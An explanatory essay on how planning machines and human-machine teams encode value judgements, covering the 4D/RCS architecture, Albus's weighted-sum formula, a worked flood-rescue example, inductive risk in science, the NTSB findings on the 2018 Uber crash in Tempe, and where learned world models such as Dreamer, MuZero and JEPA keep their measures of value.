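# Value judgements in the world models of human-machine teams: how they are set, shown and checked

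## How a planning machine predicts outcomes and ranks them

In a machine that plans ahead, a value judgement is an assessment of how good, bad, important or risky an outcome is. The machine needs these judgements because predicting outcomes is not enough to choose between them. For example, a delivery robot may correctly predict that the short route takes four minutes and passes a school gate at closing time, while the long route takes nine minutes and avoids the school. To choose a route, it must also weigh the five minutes saved against passing a crowd of children. Engineers usually supply a formula with numbers in it for this comparison, and the machine applies it every time it plans.

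The numbers used to rank plans matter most in human-machine teams that reassign tasks as they work. In these teams, the ranking determines who gets help first and how much danger the team accepts on the way. The person responsible for the result may never have seen the numbers.

### World models, value functions and teams

A world model is a machine's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict the results of an action. People make similar predictions, and *K-PWM* (2026), a paper on world models for control, gives the example of a child who expects a scolding for breaking a vase. A robot with a world model predicts how its surroundings may change under each available action, evaluates the predicted outcomes, and selects an action before it moves.

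Researchers use the term "world model" in different ways, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, warns that results based on different definitions may not be comparable. In that survey's narrow core definition, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent, the part of the system that pursues a task, chooses the action. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the same field focused on robots, gives a similar definition. The model takes the history of the robot's interactions with its surroundings, and optionally a sequence of candidate actions, and predicts how the aspects that matter to the task may change. A program that generates realistic video counts as a world model only if it also captures the effects of the robot's own actions.

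A value function supplies a rule that both definitions lack, one for telling a better future from a worse one. It gives each predicted outcome a number, with higher meaning better. Engineers often reverse the sign, so that lower means better, and call the rule a cost function. Most such rules contain weights, which are numbers that set how much one kind of outcome counts against another, for instance a minute of delay against a litre of fuel.

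A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one machine that share a task. Military writers use other names for much the same thing, such as "human-autonomy system", which Norlander (2026) defines in *Cognitive Superiority* as at least one human operator and one adaptive artificial entity working jointly towards a mission objective. Some teams also change who does what during the task, which the review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) calls role allocation. Software monitors the people, the robots and the environment, and moves roles between the people and robots. It may base these changes on the human's physical load, their mental load, the complexity of the task, or a mixture. Choosing the criterion is a value judgement, since the allocation that puts the least strain on a worker's back may not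 finish the task soonest.

In one run in *HECTOR* (2026), the operator directing the robot fleet added a new mission, cancelled a task 24 seconds in because priorities had changed, and raised the priority of another. The operator also pulled one robot off its job to help a team of eight with a delivery. The software worked each request into the running schedule.

### One node of the 4D/RCS architecture

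In some recent designs, a single generative process produces both the predicted future and the action, so evaluation has no obvious place of its own. An older design, 4D/RCS, is easier to learn from because it gives evaluation a separate, named module. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2002 as a reference architecture for unmanned military vehicles, meaning a general scheme for dividing a system into parts and connecting them. RCS stands for Real-time Control System. Albus and Barbera (2004), in *RCS*, trace it back to a theoretical model of the cerebellum, the part of the brain responsible for fine motor coordination, and to the control of laboratory robot arms. It was later applied to machine tools, factories and autonomous vehicles.

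*4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) describes an architecture made of nodes in a hierarchy. Each node takes commands from the node above it and gives commands to the nodes below. A node can be software, a person or a management unit, and the pattern is the same at every level, from the control of a single actuator up to a battalion. Most nodes have four functions.

**Sensory processing** turns sensor signals into information. Sensors do not measure the state of the world directly. They register phenomena that depend on that state, on the machine's own movements and on noise, which Albus and colleagues write as

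y = H(x, u, η)

where y is the signal, x the state of the world, u the control action and η the noise. The node compares the signals that arrive with the signals it expected and uses the difference to correct its picture of the world.

**World modelling** maintains that picture: maps, images, lists of objects, laws of physics, and a model of the machine itself. It handles two kinds of query from the rest of the node. A "What is?" query concerns the present. A "What if?" query carries a hypothetical plan, and the world model simulates the plan and returns a predicted result. Underneath lies a system model of the form

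dx/dt = f(x, u, γ)

which gives the rate at which the state changes as a function of the present state, the action and some noise γ. The simulation yields a description of what would probably happen. Whether that would be a good thing is left to another module.

The **value judgement** module computes the cost, risk and benefit of the simulated results, estimates the importance of objects and events, and assesses how reliable the node's information is. It also in effect sets policy by defining priorities, limiting risk and determining how boldly the machine pursues its goals. Its criteria change with the level. It may minimise jerk or acceleration on the lowest two levels, energy or time on the next two, and risk or exposure to enemy action on the fifth and sixth, which coordinate several vehicles. The choices that an outsider would recognise as ethical are therefore mostly at the higher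 levels, but the third level steers round obstacles, and how much room to give a pedestrian is also a value judgement.

**Behaviour generation** proposes plans and carries them out. Its planner runs a loop for as long as the planning period lasts:

1. The planner proposes a tentative plan.
2. The world model predicts the probable result.
3. The value judgement module gives that result a value.
4. A plan selector compares the value with that of the best plan so far, and keeps whichever is higher.

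When the period ends, the surviving plan goes to the node's executors, which carry it out step by step and correct for errors as they go.

The winning plan is the best of those the node had time to try, which may not be the best available. Step 4 also only compares plans with each other, so a poor plan can win if the others score lower, unless a separate limit rules it out.

A vehicle-level node plans about a minute ahead and replans every five seconds, which makes 720 rounds of ranking an hour. A node in charge of a platoon plans about an hour ahead and replans every five minutes. An operator interface lets people halt the system or alter priorities at any level, but nobody could approve 720 rankings an hour one at a time. People therefore have to influence the rankings mostly through the ranking rule or the commands that feed it. These commands carry values because, besides a task and a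 goal, they can include a priority, a speed, and the amount of risk or cost the node should accept.

The planner chooses a route by searching a cost map for the lowest-cost path. The map gives every patch of ground an estimated cost or risk of crossing it. If contact with an enemy is likely, roads and open ground have a high cost and the cover near trees has a low one, so the vehicle keeps close to the woods. If contact is unlikely, the road has the lowest cost and the vehicle takes it at speed. Albus and colleagues present this as a strength, because one small piece of information changes the vehicle's whole behaviour in a way that makes sense to people. But the costs depend on both the node's information about the enemy and the mission's priorities, so somebody who sees the vehicle leave the road for the trees cannot tell from the route alone which of the two has changed.

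### Albus's formula

James Albus, the first of the NIST report's many authors, had set out the arithmetic of value judgement eleven years earlier. Albus (1991), in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, writes it as

E = V(S)

Here S is a list of numbers that describe conditions in the world model, including the machine's own condition, such as its remaining fuel. E is a list of evaluations, and V is the rule that turns S into E. An evaluation can run from good to bad on a signed scale. In Albus's example, +10 is the best possible, +5 is good, 0 is neither good nor bad, and −7 is worse than −4.

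In its plainest form V is a weighted sum. Each evaluation e(j) adds up the inputs s(i), each multiplied by a weight:

e(j) = w(1, j) s(1) + w(2, j) s(2) + …

The weight w(i, j) sets how much input i contributes to evaluation j. The weights form a matrix with one row per input and one column per evaluation.

Albus adds a factor, (k d/dt + 1), to account for how fast the inputs are changing. Suppose four people are waiting for rescue in one street and the number is growing by three an hour, while eight are waiting in another street and the number is steady. With k at 0, the second street is worse, by 8 to 4. With k at 2 hours, the first street counts as 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so it is worse. Whoever sets k decides how much weight the machine gives to situations that are getting worse, relative to those that are already bad.

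In his worked example, happiness equals success minus expectation, plus hope minus frustration, plus love minus hate, and so on through comfort, fear, joy and despair, with every weight set to +1 or −1. He adds that different brains may use different weights, and that in the general case each individual "may have a different set of 'values'", meaning a different weight matrix. Two machines could therefore have the same sensors and make the same predictions, but rank the same plans in opposite orders without either making a factual mistake.

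Albus calls the formula a theorem, but he uses that word for statements he felt could be shown to be true, and he proves few of them. He bases his account of value judgement mostly on the psychology of emotion and the physiology of the limbic system, a set of brain structures associated with emotion. As a theory of the brain, it is an outline, which is how he describes it in his title. Engineers can put the formula to a more modest use, which is to see exactly where values enter a calculation, namely in the weights and in the choice of what to list in S and E. The formula doesn't specify what the weights should be. For a machine, he says, the goals and the criteria of success come from outside, typically from designers, programmers and operators.

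### Teams that reallocate their own tasks

A 4D/RCS hierarchy can change its structure while it is running. A group of unmanned aircraft may take commands from a base controller at take-off, then from a route controller, and from a combat controller during an attack. Designers can also choose how a node divides its work. The supervising part can assign every job and fix most of the schedule, or it can let its subordinates negotiate for jobs and resources. Albus and colleagues liken the first arrangement to micro-management and the second to a market.

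That flexibility makes the architecture a natural fit for mixed teams in which software moves tasks between people and machines as conditions change. One arrangement has five levels:

- **Level 1** is the team leader, always a single human being, who answers for what the team does. The leader sets goals, criteria of success and priority weightings.
- **Level 2** is the interface. It translates the leader's instructions into goals that the software can use, and it monitors the leader for signs of overload.
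- **Level 3** is an automated task manager, the lowest level with an overview of all the tasks. It assigns people and machines to tasks, and reassigns them.
- **Level 4** holds the managers of single tasks, usually software and sometimes people.
- **Level 5** holds the resources that do the work, human ones included.

Each level has the same four functions. A node receives a task and success criteria from the node above, draws up one or more plans, and predicts how each would affect the workload and resources under its control. Its value judgement function ranks the plans by those criteria. Behaviour generation then selects the highest-ranked plan that falls within the node's authorised power, meaning the actions it may take without referring the decision to the node above. If no plan qualifies, the node falls back on a safe course of action and informs the node above.

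This changes the leader's position a good deal. In an ordinary team the leader chooses who does what. Here level 3 repeatedly makes that choice, and the leader's wishes reach it through level 2 as goals and weightings. Errors can arise when the leader's words are translated into criteria, and again when a node applies those criteria to a case the leader never considered. The predictions can also be wrong. For example, if level 4 nodes may trade resources among themselves, the world model on level 3 can become outdated, and the task manager then ranks plans for a team that has since changed.

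### A flood rescue

*A Linear Matching Bandit Approach to Online Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes disaster response teams in which responders with medical, engineering and logistics skills work alongside survey drones and ground robots that clear debris. The pairings of people and robots change in real time as the condition of either changes. The teams aim to save lives, survey areas and deliver supplies, but a drone working on one of these aims is unavailable for the others.

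In an invented example, a river has flooded a town overnight. A rescue team of people, boats and drones has one leader, and its planning software has proposed three ways to divide the work. For each plan, the world model predicts how many people the team will reach within an hour, how likely it is that one rescuer will be injured, and how many people will still be waiting after three hours.

| Plan | People reached within an hour | Chance of one rescuer being injured | People left waiting over three hours |
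|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1% | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3% | 0 |
| C | 4.4 | 2% | 1 |

(The 4.4 is an average: in some simulated runs of plan C the boats reach four people, in others five.)

Plan A reaches the most people at the least risk to the rescuers, but it leaves two people waiting for more than three hours. Plan B leaves nobody waiting that long, but it reaches fewer people early and carries three times the risk of an injury. Plan C falls between the other two on every measure. The table alone is not enough to choose a plan.

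The team's value function gives 1 point for each person reached within the hour, takes off 50 points for each expected injury, and takes off 1 point for each person left waiting over three hours. A 1% chance of one injury is 0.01 expected injuries, so the scores are:

- Plan A: 6 − (50 × 0.01) − 2 = **3.5**
- Plan B: 4 − (50 × 0.03) − 0 = **2.5**
- Plan C: 4.4 − (50 × 0.02) − 1 = **2.4**

In Albus's notation, S for plan A is the list (6, 0.01, 2), the weight matrix is the single column (1, −50, −1), and E is 3.5. The planning loop stores plan A in the buffer with its score of 3.5. Neither plan B nor plan C scores higher, so when the planning period ends the boats set out on plan A, while two people wait.

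An inspector could check how the software arrived at the predictions in the table against the speed of the current, the number of boats and the records of earlier rescues. Even if every prediction is accurate, the 50 can't be checked this way. It treats reaching 50 more people within the hour as exactly offsetting one injured rescuer, and no river gauge or drone camera could have measured that.

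## Finding value judgements inside the predictions

The 50 is easy to find because it is written into a formula. The table of predictions contains value judgements too, and somebody made them before the software computed any score. Suppose the designers had left out the last column, for people still waiting after three hours. The weights stay at 1 point for each person reached and −50 for each expected injury, and the scores become:

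- Plan A: 6 − (50 × 0.01) = **5.5**
- Plan B: 4 − (50 × 0.03) = **2.5**
- Plan C: 4.4 − (50 × 0.02) = **3.4**

Plan A still ranks first, but its lead over plan B has grown from 1 point to 3 without anyone changing a weight, and plan C has moved ahead of plan B. Plan B's only advantage was that it left nobody waiting, and the software no longer has a record of that.

Leaving out the column also keeps people from debating how much waiting should count. With the column, a leader can ask what happens if each person left waiting subtracts more than 1 point from a plan's score. If each subtracts w points, plan A scores 5.5 − 2w and plan B stays at 2.5, so plan B wins once w passes 1.5. A fairly small change of opinion about waiting would therefore change which plan the boats follow. Without the column, there is no w to set, and someone who inspects only the value function will find nothing wrong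 with it.

Every model leaves things out, and one that didn't would be too slow to plan with. In *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, Fish and Stark (2021) say that leaving things out can even help, by drawing attention to a consideration that policymakers had ignored. They ask whether a model is reasonably related to the human values it is meant to capture, and whether people use it for a purpose that supports those values. In a planning machine, a modelling choice works as a value judgement if a different choice could change the ranking and somebody would gain or lose as a result. This is true whether or not the designer thought about the choice.

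### Six things to list

An inspector can search for these choices under six headings and record, for each choice, what the designers chose, what they could have chosen instead, and who would be better or worse off. This is easiest in hand-built software, where somebody has named the variables. A trained network may have no list of named variables, so the inspector has to infer one from its behaviour.

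1. List what the model represents. The way designers measure a quantity affects which plans do well. The flood table counts people reached, so a man who is dry in an upstairs flat adds as much to a plan's score as a woman clinging to a fence. A plain count favours plans that go to whoever is easiest to reach.

2. List what the model leaves out. One way is to go through everyone the plan could affect and ask which number would change if things went badly for them. If no number would change, the planner can harm them at no cost to the plan's score, and the same gap can occur in a reward function. The operators' training material is also worth reading, because it records what the organisation expects to meet on the job. An event that operators train for and the model doesn't contain needs an explanation.

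3. Write down the time horizon. A forecast that stops after one hour has no room for a column about three-hour waits, so a short horizon can delete the column without anyone deciding to. Short horizons favour plans whose benefits come early and whose costs come late. In 4D/RCS, Albus and colleagues give each level its own range and resolution in time and space, and the whole scheme runs from milliseconds and millimetres to months and thousands of kilometres. A node that plans an hour ahead, like the one in charge of a platoon, couldn't predict the three-hour waits. A higher node would have to do it.

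4. List the categories, and what the software infers from each. The flood table has a column for injuries to rescuers and none for injuries to residents. If a boat crushes a resident's hand against a wall, the plan loses nothing, while the same injury to a crew member would cost it 50 points. Categories also carry predictions, since software that has labelled an object usually expects it to behave like others of its kind.

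5. Check the resolution. If the flood map holds one water depth per street, a bungalow at the low end gets the average for the street, and the people in it look safer than they are. Coarse maps favour people whose situation is typical. Cut-off times have a similar effect. Somebody who waits two hours and fifty-five minutes costs a plan nothing and somebody who waits ten minutes longer costs it a full point, so the planner gains by bringing people in just under the limit, even if others then wait all night.

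6. List the thresholds at which the software accepts that something is there. When a drone's camera picks up a warm shape on a roof, the software needs some level of confidence before it enters a person in the world model. A high threshold saves the boats from wasted trips, but it also leaves some real people out of every column of the table.

The inspector can then change the entries one at a time and rerun the ranking. The inspector should record the full order and the margins as well as the winner. Plan A came first both with and without the waiting column, so checking only the winner would have missed the change.

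Fish and Stark propose four goals for people who build such models: value fidelity, appropriate accuracy, value legibility and value contestation. A written list helps most with legibility and contestation, because people can only dispute choices they can see.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether setting a threshold is a purely technical matter. Of the six headings, thresholds look the most technical, because whether there is a person on the roof is a question of fact, and it seems natural to leave it to camera experts. In 1965 one of those philosophers, Carl Hempel, introduced the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

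Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We ask for much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves what probability would be high enough.

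For a machine the argument takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the warm shape is a person. If the team sends a boat and nobody is there, the wasted trip costs F. If it sends no boat and somebody is there, the miss costs M. Sending the boat has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Writing L for the ratio M/F, this becomes

p > 1 / (1 + L)

If a miss is L times as bad as a wasted trip, sending a boat and staying put score the same when the probability is 1/(1 + L), and the boat should go when the probability is higher. This indifference point is 50% if a miss is as bad as a wasted trip, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

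An inspector can also run the calculation backwards. A threshold t implies that missing a person is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a wasted boat trip. If the software enters a person only when it is 95% sure, that ratio is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, which makes a wasted boat trip 19 times as bad as leaving someone on a roof. Probably nobody on the rescue team believes that, and an engineer may well have picked 95% because it is a familiar number. The calculation assumes that the software's percentages are accurate, that correct decisions do no harm, and that there is no third option, though there often is one, such as flying the drone closer for a second look.

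The same reasoning gives a figure for how much testing an approver should ask for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests in which people try to make an AI model do something harmful and fail. Let L now be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. The clean test results must shrink those odds by at least the factor

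τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, has a τ of 0.01. If the harm would occur at a rate of one in a hundred, the regulator needs at least 915 tests. At one in a thousand, the minimum is 9,204, and at one in ten thousand it is 92,097, which the paper describes as beyond existing practice. Someone who approves a system after 1,000 clean tests has therefore taken a position on how bad a rare failure would be.

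Some engineers already make these consequences explicit. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) defines model risk as the expected consequence of a model's wrong or unhelpful outputs. ALARP, a standard in safety engineering, stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". Using the example of software that inspects X-ray images of welds, the paper weighs model risk against the software's benefits and the risk existing practice already carries.

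Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended Rudner's argument to the stages of research that come before any conclusion. Her main case is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists fed dioxin to rats for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have classified the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: in the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote.

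A pathologist who calls every borderline case harmless will miss some cancers and make the chemical look safer than it is. Calling them all cancer makes it look more dangerous, and industry may pay for regulation it didn't need. Hiding the doses from the pathologists usually helps, but it couldn't fully work here because the two higher doses had left other visible damage in the liver. Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 count, and the number its regulators used already depended on how the borderline slides had been classified.

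The study also shows how a dose can look safe because the test groups are too small. Each dose group had 50 female rats, and the group given the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours. Some scientists took this as evidence of a safe dose. But a group of 50 is too small to reveal one extra cancer per hundred rats, and regulators have to care about effects of that size and smaller. Larger groups would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

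### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that the evidence we need depends on the stakes, but drew a different conclusion. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children, so a scientist who gives a single verdict of safe or unsafe will fail one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is wrong for every less demanding use. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

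Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's view that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting them. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his view bears little resemblance to ordinary science, since electrodynamics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them probabilities.

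Douglas's answer seems to me too important to pass over here.

She says that people treat a scientist's statement as authoritative and act on it, and that choices like those about the liver slides never reach the people who make the final decision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds the same problem in a contest to predict people's life outcomes by machine learning. The organisers wanted knowledge and had no decision to make. But if readers wrongly conclude that lives are hard to predict, governments may design less effective programmes, and if they wrongly conclude that lives are easy to predict, governments may rely on software that doesn't work. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, and bases a new version of it on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results.

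The form of communication matters in software too. Suppose a car's perception software detects a shape beside the road and computes a 60% chance that it is a parked vehicle, 30% that it is a stationary bicycle, and 10% that it is a person about to step out. If the software can pass only one label to the planner, it passes "vehicle", and the planner treats the chance of a person as zero. Now suppose it passes all three probabilities, and the loss is 1 for braking unnecessarily and 1,000 for hitting a person. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for driving on and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for braking, so the car brakes.

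Jeffrey's advice is therefore good engineering. It keeps judgements about how bad each outcome would be out of the perception software and in the value judgement module, where an inspector can find them. It also lets the machine hedge. A car can slow down a little while its software is still unsure what is ahead, although, as Jeffrey remarks, a skater who doubts the ice can't arrange to fall in only part way.

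The advice works less well as a way to keep values out of the model. Jeffrey's doctor has time to think about a particular child, but a car has about a second to decide, so somebody must set the 1 and the 1,000 in advance for every street and every person. The software can also give probabilities only to things the model contains. If nobody had included a person about to step out, the probabilities for the vehicle and the bicycle would still add up to 100%, and the planner would have no sign that anything was missing.

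### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with experimental self-driving software, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. Lawless (2022), in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, treats the car and its operator as a team that failed.

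The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's records. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
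| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

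The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the predictions went wrong because of what the software did with each label. It gave most kinds of object a typical goal, so it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated the woman as a new object and lost the record of her walking steadily across the road.

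Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing there only from a pedestrian's measured movement, and only if the label stayed the same for long enough.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held back the brakes for one second. This delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her during it. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. After the delay, the software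 was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed if this would prevent the collision, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Some of these choices were plainly value judgements by Uber. The one-second delay traded a greater risk to people in the road for fewer needless emergency stops. Needless stops can injure people in the car and cause rear-end collisions, and the NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. The rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable in effect gave no value to hitting somebody at a lower speed. The NTSB was more critical of this rule, which it found had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

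The limit on how quickly the braking could build up was another such choice. If the car had started to brake at 1.2 seconds, it would have hit the woman at about 35 mph under the limit of 5 m/s³, and at about 23 mph under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash. These are rough estimates from the recorded speeds, and they ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

The missing goal for pedestrians is harder to classify. It looks like a poor factual assumption about where people walk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this. The NTSB doesn't report that anyone at Uber decided to give less protection to people who crossed where they weren't supposed to, but the omission predictably had that effect.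 Arizona law forbade the woman to cross there, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any road.

Other failures were mostly technical. Classifying a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle was a perception error, and discarding her earlier positions does not seem to have served anyone's interests. Relying on the operator as the safeguard, however, was a judgement about acceptable risk. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

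The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed.

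The NTSB attributes the design choices to the company and doesn't name the people who made them. At the time, Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. The group later set up a safety department separate from the development teams.

Uber also changed the software so that it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, kept an object's history when its label changed, and braked at once in an emergency, even if braking could only soften the impact. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version of the software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But it had also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so we can't tell from this how many needless stops removing the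 delay would have caused at the speed the car was travelling in Tempe.

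## How trained world models acquire a measure of good

An inspector can find the 50 in the flood team's formula because somebody typed it in. Many newer machines learn their world models from recordings. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, called a latent representation, and learns to predict how the list changes when the machine acts. No number in the list has to stand for anything a person would recognise, such as a boat or a resident. The planner still has to rank its predictions, so the design needs a measure of value, and designers have put it in several places. Their choice affects whether the person responsible for the machine can read the values and change them without retraining the network.

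### Where five designs keep their values

**Dreamer: a predicted reward.** Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced Dreamer in 2020 and have since published several versions. Engineers supply a reward function, which scores each step of behaviour during training. The network learns to predict these scores along with the next latent state, so it can estimate what an imagined course of action would earn:

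V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the predicted reward at the first step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much, so γ gives more weight to early benefits, much as a short time horizon does in a hand-built planner. Dreamer uses imagined sequences to train an actor, which is a network that picks actions, and a critic, which estimates the rewards still to come. It doesn't compare plans when it acts.

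**MuZero: a model of value and little else.** DeepMind's MuZero learned go, chess, shogi and Atari games, and it does search through possible moves before acting. It converts what it observes into a hidden state. For each action it considers, it predicts the immediate reward, the value of the position reached, and which moves are worth trying next. A sequence of k actions scores

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏvₖ

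where vₖ is the estimated value of everything after the last action. Training corrects errors in these predictions only, and nothing forces the hidden state to contain enough to redraw the board. This makes an omission in the reward function more serious. If a flood planner's reward ignored people waiting on roofs, and the waiting didn't help to predict anything that the reward did count, the network would have no reason to represent them at all. A leader who later wanted to give waiting some weight would find nothing to attach the weight to.

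**JEPA: distance to a goal.** A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by predicting the latent representation of the next observation, without redrawing its pixels. It needs no reward function. An operator supplies a picture of the desired result, and the planner looks for the actions that minimise

J = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

where ẑ is the predicted latent representation at the end of the plan, z_g is that of the goal picture, and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance.

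In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained this distance to behave like a value function. They applied a penalty of 1 for every time step at which the machine was not at its goal, so that states many steps apart would end up far apart in the representation. A standard JEPA succeeded in 55% and 89% of trials on two versions of a task with a wall and a door, and in 54% of trials in a maze. The trained distance raised the first two figures to 63% and 94%, but the maze figure fell to 49%. The best results, 71%, 96% and 63%, came from a distance that could be longer in one direction than in the other, as it is for a driver on a one-way street. These distances were trained only to measure how soon the machine would reach its goal, so the school gate would not affect the delivery robot's choice between two routes.

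**Semantic World Models: weighted questions.** Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, adapted a model that answers questions about images so that it answers questions about the future. It receives an image, a proposed series of actions and a question such as whether the gripper will be touching the block. The value of a plan is

V = Σ Wᵢ × p(Aᵢ)

where p(Aᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the desired answer to question i, and Wᵢ is the weight of that question.

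Suppose the flood team's leader asks whether the boat will have reached the house (desired answer yes, weight 1) and whether anyone will be in the water (desired answer no, weight 5). One plan has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for the desired answers, so it scores 4.4. A more cautious plan has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 and scores 5.35. If the leader cuts the second weight to 1, the bolder plan scores higher, by 1.6 to 1.55, without any retraining of the model.

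In simulated tasks with blocks and a robot arm, planning with this score raised average success from 14.4% to 81.6% in one environment and from 45.3% to 76.0% in another. Berg and colleagues set the questions and weights for each task in advance. They found that plans worked better when the score rewarded early success, so the software repeats each question after every part of the plan and adds up the answers. In a four-part plan, an outcome that is achieved in the first part and lasts to the end counts four times, but only once if it is achieved in the last part. An operator who read only the list of weights would miss this preference for speed.

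**LeCun's proposal: a fixed cost beside a trained one.** Yann LeCun's position paper of 2022, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides the cost of a state s in two:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Engineers build in the intrinsic cost (IC), and learning cannot alter it. Its role is like that of pain and hunger in an animal. The trainable critic (TC) learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The IC and TC are each a weighted sum of smaller terms, and a separate module can adjust the weights to suit the task. The paper describes this architecture but reports no implementation of it.

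| Design | What a person can read | What a person can change without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | The reward function used in training, and the predicted rewards | Almost nothing, because the actor has already learned to pursue the old reward |
| MuZero | Predicted rewards and values, but not what the hidden state represents | Almost nothing |
| JEPA | The goal picture and the total distance to it | The goal, but not how much each kind of difference from it counts |
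| Semantic World Models | The questions, desired answers and weights | All three, if the model can answer the new questions accurately |
| LeCun's proposal | The fixed costs and their weights | The weights, though the critic will go on predicting the old costs until it learns the new ones |

### How an accurate prediction can get the wrong score

A goal picture seems the simplest of these ways to instruct a machine, but the planner then has to judge which of two imperfect results is closer to the picture. Latent distance may rank them wrongly even when the network has predicted both correctly. *CARE-WM* (Lin and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a point in the next room. A plan that ends on the wrong side of the dividing wall can look closer to the goal than one that ends on the way to the door.

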